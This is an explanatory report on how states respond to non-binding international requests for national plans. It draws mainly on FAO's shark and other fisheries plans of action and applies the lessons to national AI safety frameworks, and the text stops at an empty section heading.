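# Non-binding international requests for national AI safety frameworks: how states respond to such requests

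## What does it mean to ask states, without binding them, for a national plan?

International bodies often deal with a shared problem by asking every government to write its own plan, without legally requiring it. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) did this in 1999, when it asked states whose vessels regularly catch sharks to write a national plan for managing those catches and to try to have one by 2001. It made the request in an International Plan of Action, FAO's name for a voluntary text that asks states for national plans on a fisheries problem. The Committee on Fisheries, where governments review FAO's fisheries work every two years, adopted the text and two related ones that February, and the FAO Council endorsed all three in June, according to the preface to FAO's *International Plan of Action for reducing incidental catch of seabirds* (1999).

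A national plan here is any government document, whatever its title, that sets out what the state will do about a named problem. A request is a passage in an international text that encourages, invites, urges or calls on states to write one.

### Soft law and its verbs

Lawyers call such texts soft law, meaning international texts that states agree to or endorse but that create no legal obligation. Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen, in *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions*, extend the term to insurance requirements and laboratory practices, and Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, note that scholars have not reached consensus on the concept, although it has existed for years. The narrower sense is more useful for requests to governments, but even in that sense soft law is not sharply separated from ordinary law. Ku and Diehl (2009), in *International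 Law*, describe a continuum from treaties to UN General Assembly resolutions and codes of conduct, including a 1985 FAO code on pesticides.

General Assembly resolutions are generally recommendations that do not bind even the states that vote for them, except on matters of the UN's own budget and administration, according to a 1986 opinion by the UN Secretariat's lawyers. The opinion is included in *Guidelines for United Nations Resolutions* (2020), a manual from UNITAR, the UN's training institute for diplomats. A government can therefore vote to urge all states to write a plan and not write one itself, without breaking any rule. As Ku and Diehl point out, however, the resolution may later serve as evidence of customary law, which develops from what states do in the belief that they are legally required to do it.

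In a non-binding text, diplomats signal how much they want something through the verb that opens the paragraph. The United Nations' *Drafting Resolutions* lists common verbs alphabetically, without ranking them, and includes the five that matter here (calls upon, encourages, invites, requests, urges). Negotiators do rank them. IUCN Japan, the Japanese arm of a global conservation union, published a guide to the verbs in biodiversity decisions, *生物多様性条約締約国会議決議において使用される動詞とその強弱* (2012), which gives the order from weak to strong as encourage, invite, call upon, urge. "Encourage" has the tone of "do your best", while "urge" adds that the matter is pressing. But IUCN Japan also warns that there are many exceptions and that drafters sometimes use the verbs without any clear distinction, so a single "invites" is weak evidence of how much they wanted something.

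"Requests" is usually addressed to the organisation's own staff, for whom, as UNITAR explains, every resolution is a mandate. The word is therefore close to an instruction when the Assembly addresses the Secretary-General, but only a recommendation when it addresses a state. FAO's *Summary of the Review on the Implementation of the International Plan* (2012) shows both kinds of wording, with "encourages" used for states, while the Committee on Fisheries "requested" FAO to report on progress with the shark text. "Takes note" is weaker than all of these verbs. The Assembly confirmed in 2001 that the phrase expresses neither approval nor disapproval, so a body that merely takes note of a report recommending national plans has not asked states for anything.

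The shark text combines requests of different strengths. Its drafters encouraged all concerned states to implement it, and wrote that a state "should adopt" a plan if its vessels target sharks or regularly catch them by accident. They wrote that states "should strive" to have the plan by 2001, so the deadline has the softest wording even though it looks like the firmest element. Such vagueness can be deliberate. In its guidance for delegations, the United Nations (2018) acknowledges that negotiators sometimes use "constructive ambiguity" to get agreement on a sensitive text, and its editors try to preserve the intended vagueness in all six official languages.

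There is good evidence that wording affects what states do even when a text is not binding. The effect is hard to isolate because states usually weaken the wording of tasks they do not intend to perform, so a researcher cannot tell whether a task was left undone because of the weak wording or the original reluctance. Linos and Pegram (2016), in *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements*, avoided this problem by studying the 1991 Paris Principles, a non-binding standard for the design of national human rights institutions that states had almost no chance to dilute. They compared 22 institutional safeguards across 107 countries. Democracies and authoritarian states both followed the firm terms closely, but authoritarian states ignored the flexibly worded tasks or put less effort into them. The study compared firm and flexible descriptions of tasks, not opening verbs such as "encourages"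 and "urges", and it covered human rights institutions rather than national plans. It is therefore better evidence for specifying exactly what a plan should contain than for negotiating over the opening verb.

A treaty can make the same request binding. Under Article 6 of the Convention on Biological Diversity (1992), each party must develop national strategies, plans or programmes for conserving biodiversity, in accordance with its conditions and capabilities. Under Article 4 of the Paris Agreement (2015), each party must prepare, communicate and maintain successive national climate plans. A party that submits no climate plan breaches the agreement, unlike a state without a shark plan, which has broken no obligation. But the Paris Agreement does not oblige a party to meet the target in its plan. Because a binding duty to plan is mostly limited to planning, much of what can go wrong after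 a non-binding request can also go wrong after a treaty.

### Five steps from request to effect

Between the moment when an international body asks for plans and any improvement in the problem, five things have to happen:

1. The body makes the request.
2. A state adopts a plan, that is, formally approves one.
3. The plan has definite content: measures, dates and responsible authorities that an outsider could check.
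4. The state carries the measures out. This is implementation.
5. The underlying problem changes because of the request or the plan. This is effectiveness.

Compliance is a separate idea that varies with the request, since it only means doing what the request asked. If the request was only for a plan, a state has fully complied at step two. In the shark text, FAO also asked states to assess their shark stocks regularly, review the plan's implementation at least every four years, and report on progress every two years.

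A hypothetical case shows how a state can complete step two without reaching step five. Suppose a coastal state's fleet lands 10,000 tonnes of shark a year from a stock that shrinks by 5 percent annually. The fisheries ministry writes a twelve-page plan that promises to promote research and to consider catch limits where appropriate. The cabinet approves it before the deadline, and an official ticks "yes" on the international questionnaire. The state has complied with the request, but the fleet still lands 10,000 tonnes a year and the stock keeps shrinking, because the plan contained no specific measures to carry out. If the ministry had included a limit of 6,000 tonnes but hired no inspectors, the process would have failed at step four. Even with inspectors at every port, the stock might keep shrinking if foreign fleets caught the same migrating sharks on the high seas.

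The opposite error is also possible. If the price of shark fin collapsed and landings halved, the stock might recover in a country with a worthless plan. Step five therefore needs a comparison with what would have happened without the plan, which is much harder to obtain than a count of plans.

Follow-up is what the requesting body does after making the request, such as sending questionnaires, conducting reviews, keeping public registers, and providing technical help or funding. In the shark text, FAO promised to provide a list of experts and report on progress every two years. It also promised to help states prepare and carry out their plans, including through projects in those countries, but only as far as its governing conference directed. Follow-up can in principle affect any of the later steps. Step two is the easiest to monitor because an official in Rome can check whether a document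 exists without knowing what happens at the docks.

### Why states choose texts that do not bind

The standard explanation comes from the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, in their article "Hard and Soft Law in International Governance" (2000), which is included in Ku and Diehl's collection. They judge how hard a law is by three properties: how binding the obligation is, how precise the text is, and how far states delegate interpretation and enforcement to a third party such as a court. Hard law is high on all three. Soft law is weaker on one or more of them, and each can vary independently. The shark text scores very low on obligation and low on delegation, since FAO may report but cannot rule on anyone's conduct. It scores higher on precision because it includes a date, a review interval and an outline of what a plan should contain.

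One advantage of a non-binding text is that states can agree on it with much less effort. A government that will be legally answerable for a clause has reason to fight over it, demand exceptions, and worry about cases that may never arise. It may also need its legislature's consent.

Uncertainty is another reason. States that do not yet know how serious a problem is, or which remedy works, risk locking themselves into the wrong rule if they sign a precise and binding one. A softer text lets them act on what they know and revise as they learn. (A binding treaty can include renegotiation clauses for the same purpose, so this is an advantage of degree.)

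A voluntary text with no tribunal also takes little away from a state's sovereignty, its claim to decide its own affairs. States lose the most sovereignty when an outside body can interpret their obligations and pronounce on how they govern at home. Abbott and Snidal add that soft law makes compromise easier among states that differ in power and interests; for example, a state that wants strong action and a state that wants very little can both accept "should strive".

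The drawback is that non-binding commitments are less credible. As Ku and Diehl note in introducing the article, hard law makes commitments more believable, and other governments can plan around a promise better when breaking it has consequences. Some of this loss of credibility may be temporary. Wallach and colleagues observe that soft law can precede a treaty, letting states test commitments before they formalise them. They cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which was not binding when states adopted it in 1948.

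K4DD's *Shaping the Future of AI* (2025), a short analysis from a research programme at the Institute of Development Studies in Britain, applies much the same reasoning to AI. It attributes the popularity of non-binding AI agreements to their speed, their adaptability and the lack of built-in consequences for non-compliance, which attracts more participants. But if states join because they can ignore the text without consequence, a long list of signatories is weak evidence that they mean to act on it.

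Abbott and Snidal see a weak text as a sensible first move under difficult conditions, but it may also be a way to avoid acting. According to *Deflective Cooperation*, an article on conventional arms control in the Cold War, states may create a weak institution to save face when they are under social pressure to create something but have a lasting disagreement about whether to create it at all. The wording of a request will rarely show which motive is behind it, since both produce the same "encourages" and "should strive". What governments do at the later steps is better evidence.

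### Why a plan and not a fixed measure

A body that cannot bind states could still recommend one specific measure to all of them, such as a catch limit or a ban on a type of gear. The shark text contains no explicit argument for choosing plans over measures, but the reasons are fairly easy to infer from it.

The drafters lacked the facts to set a common rule. Data on catches, fishing effort, landings and trade were scarce, as was knowledge of the biology of many species, and even identifying the species was a problem. Without measuring a stock, states could not set a sensible catch limit for it. Circumstances also differed widely. "Shark" in the text includes skates, rays and chimaeras, which some fleets target and others catch by accident. In some poor regions, shark is a traditional source of food and income that the drafters wanted to protect, so a single limit would have been pointless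 in some places and harmful in others.

FAO asked for plans and left each state responsible for developing, implementing and monitoring its own. States were to assess their stocks first and use the results to decide whether they needed a plan. A state that decided against one was still to collect basic data and revisit the decision regularly. When states do this properly, they produce new information and make a ministry answerable for the problem.

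This freedom also has a drawback. A government that chooses the content of its plan can include very little, and outsiders then find it harder to show that the government has fallen short than if the body had recommended a specific limit in tonnes. Some of the difficulty moves from step two, where governments might have refused a common measure, to step three.

### What a national AI safety framework is

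A national AI safety framework is a government's plan for managing serious risks from AI, including those from frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. The plan sets out who is responsible, what measures apply and how the government will review them. There is no agreed international definition. A statute with an implementation plan could qualify whatever its title, while a document called "AI Safety Framework" might not if it names no authority and no measures.

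Most government documents about AI are not safety frameworks. A general AI strategy typically deals with investment, skills, computing power, data and the use of AI in public services, often with some pages on ethics or trust. It counts as a safety framework only to the extent that those pages cover responsibility, measures and review. Other documents are national sets of principles. Wallach and colleagues give Canada's guiding principles and Australia's AI Ethics Principles as examples, and describe the resulting landscape as fragmented. A principle such as "AI systems should be safe" expresses a value, and a country can hold it sincerely for years without assigning any official to check a system.

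Companies also publish documents called safety frameworks, which are easy to confuse with national ones. In a company framework, a developer typically describes which dangerous capabilities it will test its own models for and what safeguards it will apply if it finds them. The framework covers only that developer, which can rewrite it unless a law says otherwise. A government can make company frameworks part of its national framework, for instance by requiring developers to have one and appointing a body to inspect it. A national framework also has to cover matters that no single developer controls, such as who responds when an AI system disrupts a power grid or a hospital. A country with no frontier developer on its territory could therefore still have use for one.

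A request for national AI safety frameworks would go to states, which fits how AI diplomacy currently works. In *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Natorski (2025) finds that many companies and civil society groups now take part in the negotiations, but that states keep the decisive say in setting agendas, bargaining, and carrying out the resulting soft-law commitments.

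## How many states wrote the fisheries plans they were asked for?

The shark text is one of four International Plans of Action. Governments adopted it in 1999 along with two others, one on the seabirds that longline fishing boats hook by accident and one on fishing capacity, roughly the amount of fish a fleet can catch. The fourth, from 2001, deals with illegal, unreported and unregulated fishing, meaning fishing that breaks the rules, that nobody declares, or that happens where there are no rules. FAO calls the document that a state writes in response a National Plan of Action.

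All four International Plans of Action fall under the 1995 Code of Conduct for Responsible Fisheries. *Review of the Implementation of the International Plan of Action* (Fischer, Erikstein and colleagues, 2012) describes the Code as a voluntary set of principles and standards that also guides the drafting of further texts, including the shark plan. The Code covers eight fields, from fisheries management and fish farming to trade and research, and each plan addresses a single problem within them.

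Under this arrangement, FAO finds out what states have done by sending its members one long questionnaire on the Code and everything attached to it. It then reports the answers to the Committee on Fisheries. In presenting one of these reports, FAO (2022) invited the Committee to note the progress and advise on the gaps.

### The shark request, clause by clause

The shark plan has the best record of the four. Some of the pressure for it came from outside FAO. The parties to CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, took up the shark trade in the mid-1990s, and their discussions helped to start the work, according to *Global governance guard rails for sharks* (Gilman, Chaloupka and colleagues, 2023).

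The request covers states in whose waters anyone catches sharks and states whose vessels catch sharks on the high seas. All catches count, including recreational and accidental ones. The request also treats rays and skates as sharks, so few coastal countries fall clearly outside it.

In 2005 FAO convened a group of experts to find out why states had done so little. The experts reported that the plans' voluntary status had caused confusion because it was hard to reconcile with the need for practical action.

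**Each state judges its own need.** Gilman and colleagues point out that the drafters set no threshold above which a state should have a plan, so each government has to decide what it means to catch sharks "regularly". A country whose shrimp trawlers bring up 200 tonnes of rays a year could defend a decision to write a plan or not to write one.

The Comoros have neither a shark plan nor a seabird plan, but a table listing only which plans exist would not show that they have a better reason for lacking the seabird plan. They belong to the Indian Ocean Tuna Commission (IOTC), a regional fisheries management organisation (a treaty body that can set binding fishing rules for its members). The commission's secretariat tracks members' shark and seabird plans, as in IOTC's *Status of NPOAs 2024* (2024). IOTC records that the Comoros have no longline fleet and no vessels south of 25 degrees south,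 and that their mostly small-scale boats work within 24 miles of the coast, where the risk to seabirds is low. That is a good reason not to write a seabird plan. The case for not writing a shark plan is weaker. The Comoros prohibit shark fishing but find the ban hard to enforce among small boats, and they still send the commission data on shark catches.

**A plan by 2001.** The soft deadline gave states about two years.

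FAO asked states to review their plans at least every four years. Outsiders counting plans can use this to tell a current plan from an old one. If nobody has revised or assessed a plan within four years, the state still has a plan but has stopped doing part of what FAO asked.

**Reporting to FAO.** States report on their progress through the questionnaire on the Code, and nothing happens to a government that leaves it blank.

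We can count the states that have a plan, but the clause on need makes it harder to say how many of the states that ought to have one do. That depends on whether each state needs a plan, which only its own government was asked to judge, and many governments have never done so.

### From two plans in 2001 to 48 in 2022

Gilman and colleagues found that only Japan and the United States had a shark plan by 2001. At the Committee's 2003 session, several governments said they had made no significant progress and mostly blamed missing data. In 2005 the experts worried that the shark plan was becoming less of a priority. In 2008 the UN General Assembly noted how few countries had adopted a plan, called on states to act urgently, and asked FAO for a full report on what they had done. The Committee made the same request in 2011.

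The resulting review covers 26 governments that each reported at least one percent of the world's shark catch between 2000 and 2009, and together accounted for about 84 percent of it. There is little doubt that these states needed a plan, so the sample is a fair test of the request, though it leaves out the smaller fishing nations. About two thirds of the governments replied to FAO, and the reviewers used other sources for the rest.

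In its summary of June 2012, FAO counted 17 governments with an adopted plan and 5 that were preparing one (Brazil, India, Peru, Sri Lanka and Thailand). Four had none: Iran, Nigeria, Pakistan and Yemen. FAO's wording is that these four had not yet "implemented" the international plan, but the count only shows whether a national plan existed. Sorted by the year of the first plan, FAO's list looks like this:

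| Year | Governments with a first plan that year | Running total out of 26 |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Japan, United States | 2 |
| 2004 | Australia, Mexico, United Kingdom | 5 |
| 2005 | Senegal | 6 |
| 2006 | Malaysia, Taiwan, Venezuela | 9 |
| 2007 | Canada | 10 |
| 2008 | New Zealand | 11 |
| 2009 | Argentina; France, Portugal and Spain through a European Union plan | 15 |
| 2010 | Indonesia | 16 |
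| 2011 | South Korea | 17 |

Seven years after the deadline, 15 of the 26 largest shark-catching governments still had no plan. Fischer and colleagues saw significant progress in FAO's reports of 2009 and 2011, and thought international attention had motivated governments. They may be right, but three of the four additions in 2009 came from a single EU decision.

Lack and Sant had published a separate count a year earlier in *The future of sharks* (2011), a review for the conservation organisations TRAFFIC and Pew. They found plans in 13 of the top 20 shark-catching states and entities. The count is also 13 for the first 20 names in FAO's table, which is ordered by catch.

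FAO has two official figures for the number of plans adopted as of 2012, 17 in its June summary and 18 in the final version of its review. The summary went to the Committee while governments could still send corrections, which they could do until the end of August. In the final version, Fischer and colleagues count 18 adopted plans and 5 on the way, which leaves 3 governments with neither. The calculations below use 17 because the June table shows exactly which governments FAO included.

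Gilman and colleagues made the widest count, collecting plans in August 2022 from FAO's database and by writing to officials and other experts. They found 55 adopted plans, 47 from nations, 1 from a territory and 7 from regional bodies. Another 11 nations had drafts.

They also report that 14 countries first adopted plans from 2001 to 2006, and 34 countries and territories did so from 2007 to 2021. That is about 2.3 a year in both periods. Averages over periods this long would hide a short burst, but they give no sign that the General Assembly's appeal or FAO's review permanently sped up adoption.

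Some governments were very late. India was still drafting its plan in 2012 and adopted it in 2021, twenty years after the requested date. Thailand also moved from a draft to an adopted plan, and Pakistan went from nothing to a draft. Iran and Nigeria had neither a draft nor a plan in 2012 or 2022.

Sources can disagree even on when a state adopted its plan. FAO's 2012 table lists a plan for Indonesia from 2010, while Gilman and colleagues say Indonesia first adopted one in 2015. Perhaps one of them accepted a document that the other regarded as a draft, but that is a guess. Indonesia lands about 14 percent of the world's reported shark catch, so the choice of date makes a large difference to any catch-weighted count for the years in between.

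### Does the European Union's plan count for Spain?

FAO's count of 17 includes Spain, France and Portugal because the EU adopted a shark plan in 2009. Gilman and colleagues count that plan as one of their seven regional plans, and list Spain, France and Portugal, with Nigeria and Iran, as the countries with a high shark catch that have neither a plan nor a draft.

If the three EU members are removed from FAO's count, it falls from 17 of 26 (65 percent) to 14 of 26 (54 percent). Among the first twenty names in the table, it falls from 13 to 10, or half. The United Kingdom was still in the EU in 2012, but it stays in the count because it had written its own plan in 2004.

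Both rules are defensible. The EU is a member of FAO in its own right and runs a common fisheries policy, so Spain might have little left to decide in a separate plan. The request went to states, though, and FAO ranks Spain third by catch. FAO's rule is sensible for judging whether some plan covers the Spanish fleet, but Spain did not write a plan when asked.

The same choice affects the 2023 study's catch figures. Countries with neither a plan nor a draft account for 26.9 percent of the world's shark catch, and the five high-catch countries just named make up 18.3 percentage points of that. Much of the catch attributed to countries without plans therefore comes from fleets that an EU plan covers.

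Regional bodies in Central America, the Mediterranean, the Pacific Islands, West Africa and elsewhere have also adopted plans. Together with the EU's, these plans cover 68 of the 164 countries and territories in the study.

### 29 percent of countries, 66.5 percent of the catch

Gilman and colleagues examined 164 countries and territories and found that 48 (29 percent) had adopted a fisheries plan of their own.

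But those 48 states landed 66.5 percent of the world's reported shark catch from 2016 to 2020, or roughly 459,000 of 690,000 tonnes a year on average. The share falls to 11.9 percent, or about 82,000 tonnes a year, if only states with current plans are counted.

The 29 percent is low partly because the 164 include every country and territory in FAO's database that had landed any sharks or rays in at least one year since 1950. About half of them (83) now land 300 tonnes a year or less. FAO asked for plans from states that target sharks or catch them regularly, so some of the 116 without an adopted plan, though nobody knows how many, probably had no reason to write one, as with the Comoros and seabirds.

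The share of catch has the opposite bias, since a few large fishing nations decide it. Twenty-two countries land almost 80 percent of the world's sharks. Fourteen of them have plans and account for 58 of the 66.5 percentage points, so the other 34 adopters add only 8.5. India alone lands about 8 percent. If India's government had waited a little longer, the number of adopters would have dropped from 48 to 47 and the share of catch from 66.5 to about 58 percent. Because one government's decision can change the share of catch that much, it is a poor guide to how states in general respond to a request, although it may be the better guide to how many sharks live under some kind of plan. It also depends on countries' reports of their landings, which leave out the sharks that crews throw back dead.

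The 11.9 percent follows from the four-year clause. Gilman and colleagues call a plan current if the state adopted, revised or assessed it within the past four years, or if its timeline runs to at least 2023. Only 7 of the 55 plans pass. The median year of the latest version is 2012, so a typical plan was already ten years old when the researchers collected it. An old plan is not necessarily a dead one, since officials may go on applying measures from a document that they never got round to revising. The figure does show that most states with a plan stopped doing what FAO had asked after the first step. (The next section deals with what the plans contain and whether they changed anything.)

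Counting regional plans gives a fourth answer. Gilman and colleagues report that 59 percent of the 116 states without their own plan have no regional plan either, so about 48 of them do have one. With the 48 states that have their own plan, this means some shark plan applies to roughly 96 of 164 states, or just under 60 percent.

The 116 countries and territories are those without an adopted plan, including 11 that have a draft. In one sentence the researchers describe the 116 as having "no draft or adopted" plan, but elsewhere they give that number as 105. The second figure must be right, because 48 with a plan, 11 with a draft and 105 with neither add up to 164.

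The large shark-catching countries are probably the fairest group for judging how governments respond, because the request plainly applied to them. Leaving out the EU plan in both years, 14 of 26 (54 percent) had a plan in 2012 and 14 of 22 (64 percent) had one in 2022. The comparison is rough because fewer countries were above one percent of world catch in 2022. Still, the figures suggest that about a third of the governments with the clearest reason to write a plan had not adopted one two decades after the deadline.

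### What governments report about the other three plans

FAO's figures for seabirds, fishing capacity and illegal fishing come from governments' own answers to the questionnaire. FAO's *Progress in the Implementation of the Code of Conduct for Responsible Fisheries* (2022) reports that 99 members answered in 2022, half of the total and down from 119 in 2020. The number rose to 136, or 69 percent, in 2024, according to FAO's *Progress in the implementation of the code of conduct for responsible fisheries* (2024).

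These figures count respondents rather than states, because the EU answers most questions on behalf of its members. In the round that FAO (2012) analysed, the only respondents from the European region were the EU and three countries outside it. The EU still answered for its members on most subjects in the round that FAO (2024) broke down by region. A percentage of respondents therefore gives the entire EU the same weight as one small island state.

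Trends are also hard to read because the group of respondents keeps changing. The share of respondents who said that their fisheries caught sharks rose from 46 percent in 2020 to 53 percent in 2022. But the number of respondents fell from 119 to 99, so the number of governments giving that answer probably fell, from about 55 to about 52.

The 53 percent is also odd because 94 percent of respondents to the same questionnaire said that they had a coastline. It is hard to believe that over 40 percent of governments have coasts where no boat ever catches a ray. Some officials may have read "sharks" in the everyday sense, which excludes rays, or may not have known what their boats caught. Whatever the reason, a government that reports no shark catch never reaches the question of whether it needs a plan.

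The percentages for the national plans call for similar care, because FAO calculates most of them from a subset of the respondents. For seabirds, 61 percent had written a plan, but that is 61 percent of the governments whose own assessment had found that they needed one. Starting from 100 respondents, the filter works like this:

1. 82 have longline, trawl or gillnet fishing in their waters.
2. 42 of those have assessed it.
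3. 30 of the assessments found that the country needed a seabird plan.
4. 18 of those governments wrote one.

So the 61 percent amounts to about 18 percent of all respondents. Forty governments never made an assessment, and 12 found that they needed a plan but didn't write one. The subset is also broader than the original request, which concerned only longline fishing.

| Plan | FAO's figure for 2022 | Base for that figure | Rough share of all respondents |
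|---|---|---|---|
| Seabirds | 61 percent | Governments whose assessment found a need | 18 percent |
| Fishing capacity | 45 percent | Governments that had begun a capacity assessment | 22 percent |
| Illegal fishing | 67 percent | Respondents in general | 67 percent |

The last column is calculated by multiplication and is approximate because FAO leaves out governments that skipped a question. Still, the gap between illegal fishing and the other two is too wide to be explained by rounding. Part of it could come from the questions, since FAO reports the figure for illegal fishing without first limiting the group to governments that had made an assessment. Governments were also more likely to consider illegal fishing a problem of their own (83 percent of respondents) than excess fleet capacity (55 percent).

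The answers on sharks fit the same pattern of governments not making assessments. In 2022, 76 percent of the governments that reported catching sharks had assessed whether they needed a national plan, and every government that made an assessment concluded that it did. Because each state may judge its own need, at least a few might be expected to conclude that they don't need a plan. That none did suggests that governments with doubts about needing a plan tend not to make the assessment.

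All these figures exclude the half of FAO's members that did not answer the questionnaire in 2022. A ministry with a new plan has more reason to fill in a long form than one with nothing to report, so the true shares are probably lower. It is impossible to tell how much lower from the questionnaire alone.

The Committee's most recent session was due to run from 7 to 11 September 2026 in Rome, according to Marine Ireland's *Committee on Fisheries, COFI37*. In FAO's list of papers for the session, one document covers progress under the Code, the state of world fisheries and the indicators for the UN's ocean goal. Illegal fishing has its own paper, but none of the eleven titles mentions sharks, seabirds or fleet capacity. As the meeting opened, FAO celebrated ten years of the Port State Measures Agreement, a binding treaty that helps ports keep out illegal catches. The official record of decisions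 usually appears well after a session ends. FAO's *COFI36 Documents* (2024) dates the report of the July 2024 session to 27 September, eleven weeks after the session closed. At that pace, the report on the 2026 session would appear in late November.

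## Did the fisheries plans change how fishing was managed?

Most of the shark plans contain little that an outsider could check. Gilman and colleagues read all 55 adopted plans and counted 414 objectives, of which only 31 (7.5 percent) were specific, measurable and timebound. All 31 came from 13 plans, and the other 42 plans had none.

An objective such as keeping shark stocks healthy meets none of these criteria, because officials can disagree about what "healthy" means and there is no deadline for achieving it. FAO is partly responsible, because several governments copied the ten aims of the international text into their plans as objectives, and none of the ten is specific or measurable.

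### Process, impact and outcome objectives

Gilman and colleagues also sorted objectives by how directly they concern the sharks themselves.

- A **process objective** is about preparatory work, such as training port staff to identify shark species.
- An **impact objective** is about a change in fishing. An example is that every vessel in a fleet switches, by a set date, to gear that catches fewer sharks.
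- An **outcome objective** is about the sharks, for instance raising the total weight of adult females in a stock above 30 percent of what it would be without fishing.

Only an outcome objective commits a government to a result for the shark population, and none of the 55 plans contained one that was specific and measurable. A government can fully meet a process objective without saving any sharks, and it can meet an impact objective while the stock keeps shrinking.

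Scientists have made fewer than 100 stock assessments for about 1,250 species of sharks and rays, and many were inconclusive. Gilman and colleagues accept that governments with so little data may have to start with more modest objectives. But poor data does not explain why so few of those objectives were measurable and had a deadline.

Governments were better at specifying activities than results. Twenty-eight of the plans included at least one specific, measurable activity with a date. Most of those dates had passed by the time of the study, and only five of the seven current plans (those of Ecuador, India, Papua New Guinea, South Africa and Thailand) had a timetable running to 2023 or later.

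Governments or regional bodies had assessed 9 of the 55 plans and reported meeting at least one definite objective for 3 of them. Nobody had assessed the other 46, so they cannot be counted as failures. Vague objectives also make plans hard to assess. New Zealand's reviewers complained that without performance measures their judgements of the country's shark plan were "somewhat subjective", and that they did not always agree.

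Governments describe the results much more favourably when FAO asks them. In the questionnaire answers that Gilman and colleagues cite, 29 countries with plans rated their own implementation at 79 to 84 percent, depending on whether the question was about policy, legislation, institutions or operations. An official could sincerely rate progress towards "improved management" at 80 percent, and no one could show that the figure should have been 30.

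### Canada's plan against three standards

Davis and Worm (2013), in *The International Plan of Action for Sharks*, compared Canada's plan with its own stated goals, Australia's plan and FAO's guidance. They also used comments from fishers and other interested groups at a meeting on Atlantic sharks.

Canada had a reputation as a leader in shark management, and Davis and Worm describe it as one of the first countries to write a plan, although it did so six years after the requested date. They nevertheless concluded that Canada had not effectively adopted FAO's principles. The plan had no timelines, performance indicators or list of priority species, and it was written without involving the people affected. Most importantly for the question of effect, Davis and Worm could not directly link the plan to any management measures. Canada did manage some of its shark fisheries, with quotas for spiny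 dogfish on both coasts, but this does not show that the plan led to those quotas.

Davidson, Krawchuk and Dulvy (2016), in *Why have global shark and ray landings declined*, gave 22 shark plans a score of up to 20 points for how fully each addressed FAO's ten aims. Australia's plan scored highest, with 17, and Japan's lowest, with 5. They named Canada's among the more comprehensive. This is compatible with Davis and Worm's judgement of Canada's plan, because Davis and Worm looked for commitments that someone could later enforce or review, and a ministry can write a page on each of the ten aims without committing itself to a date or a number.

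Davidson and colleagues add, based on a shark specialist's account, that the more complete plans of Australia, Canada and the United States mostly reflected sound management already in place. If so, good management may produce good plans rather than result from them.

### Shark rules in countries with and without a plan

Governments adopted rules for shark fishing after 1999. In 2012 FAO found that 15 of the 26 largest shark-catching states and entities regulated finning, the practice of cutting off a shark's fins and dumping the body at sea. It also found that 19 of the 26 had other shark measures, including licences, catch quotas and gear restrictions.

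To see whether the plans had anything to do with this, one can sort FAO's lists by whether a government had adopted a plan.

| | With an adopted plan (17) | Without one (9) |
|---|---|---|
| Finning rules | 11 (65 percent) | 4 (44 percent) |
| Other shark measures | 14 (82 percent) | 5 (56 percent) |

Governments with plans had more rules, but this is weak evidence that the plans led to them. The groups are tiny, and the EU's single plan and finning rule count three times, for Spain, France and Portugal. Without those three, 57 percent of governments with plans had a finning rule, compared with 44 percent of those without plans, and one more country with a rule in the second group would close the gap.

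Some countries also regulated finning before they had a plan, so the plans don't explain those rules. According to Davidson and colleagues, the EU's finning rule took effect in 2003, six years before the EU adopted its plan. Sri Lanka required boats to land sharks with their fins attached from 2001 and was still working on a plan in 2012. Nigeria and Yemen regulated finning without a plan.

Regional fisheries management organisations were making rules at the same time. Twenty-five of the 26 governments belonged to at least one such body, and most of these bodies had binding shark measures, such as finning rules or bans on catching certain species. Nine of the 26 did not regulate finning in their own waters but had to follow regional finning rules on the high seas. The regional rules applied to states with and without a plan, so a count of measures does not separate the effect of those rules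 from any effect of the plans.

Comparing early adopters with other countries also cannot show whether the plans changed fishing, because early adopters tended to be large shark fishers already. The 14 countries that adopted plans by 2006 land 30 percent of the world's sharks. The 34 later adopters land 37 percent, and more than half of that comes from Indonesia and India. Countries with older plans therefore catch more sharks on average, but this is not evidence that the plans increased their catch. A fair test would compare countries that have plans with similar countries that don't, and nobody has done this for the shark plans.

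Even a real increase in rules might not have saved many sharks. Gilman and colleagues found that the most common measures in the plans were finning bans and bans on keeping the catch, with 31 of each. A finning ban does little for species that fishers also sell for meat, and a ban on keeping sharks does little for those already dead when the crew hauls in the line. The promising approach for such species is to catch fewer in the first place, but only 12 of the 55 plans required a change to fishing gear for that purpose.

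### What happened to the sharks

Shark populations are in poor condition. The conservation union IUCN classes a third of the 1,199 species it has assessed as threatened, mainly because of fishing. *Half a century of global decline in oceanic sharks and rays* (Pacoureau and colleagues, 2021) combined 57 records of abundance for 18 oceanic species and found that their numbers had fallen by 71 percent since 1970.

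This shows that the request did not solve the problem, but the plans may still have had an effect. The 71 percent fall includes almost three decades before FAO asked for plans, and the later decline might have been steeper without them. The figure also covers only sharks of the open ocean, where regional bodies have much of the authority over fishing, while about three quarters of the threatened sharks and rays live near coasts.

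Davidson and colleagues came closest to a proper test. Reported landings of sharks and rays peaked at about 896,000 tonnes in 2003 and had fallen by almost 20 percent by 2011. FAO had said it hoped better management was part of the reason. The researchers tried to explain the change in landings in 126 countries using measures of fishing pressure, fisheries management and the local ecosystem. The measures of management included the age and score of each country's shark plan.

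The analysis used a random forest, a method that builds thousands of decision trees from random parts of the data. It ranks each factor by how much worse the predictions become when random values replace the real ones. The two factors that best explained the changes in landings were the number of people living near the coast and the volume of shark meat exports. Landings fell most where these were high, as one would expect if fishers were running out of sharks. The shark plans ranked fairly high among the management measures, but management as a whole had marginal influence.

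The scores help explain this. Countries with a finished plan accounted for 64 percent of landings, but countries with a relatively comprehensive plan accounted for only 9 percent. Landings changed little in the countries with some of the best plans, falling by less than 2,000 tonnes each in Australia, Chile and Uruguay and rising in the United States.

Landings are an ambiguous measure of the plans' effect, since they fall when a government restricts fishing but also when the sharks are gone, and they can rise because officials record catches better. The study period was also short. Of the 17 large shark-catching governments with a plan in FAO's 2012 count, 8 had adopted it in 2007 or later, which left those plans little time to affect landings by 2011. The study is good evidence that the plans had no large worldwide effect in their first decade, but it doesn't rule out a small effect or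 a later one.

Gilman and colleagues call their findings on the plans' effect inconclusive. They suggest that countries might be treating the plan as a way to satisfy a voluntary obligation instead of using it to manage fishing. This is a guess about motives, but it fits the fact that many governments never revised or assessed their plans after adopting them.

### Seabirds in the Falkland Islands

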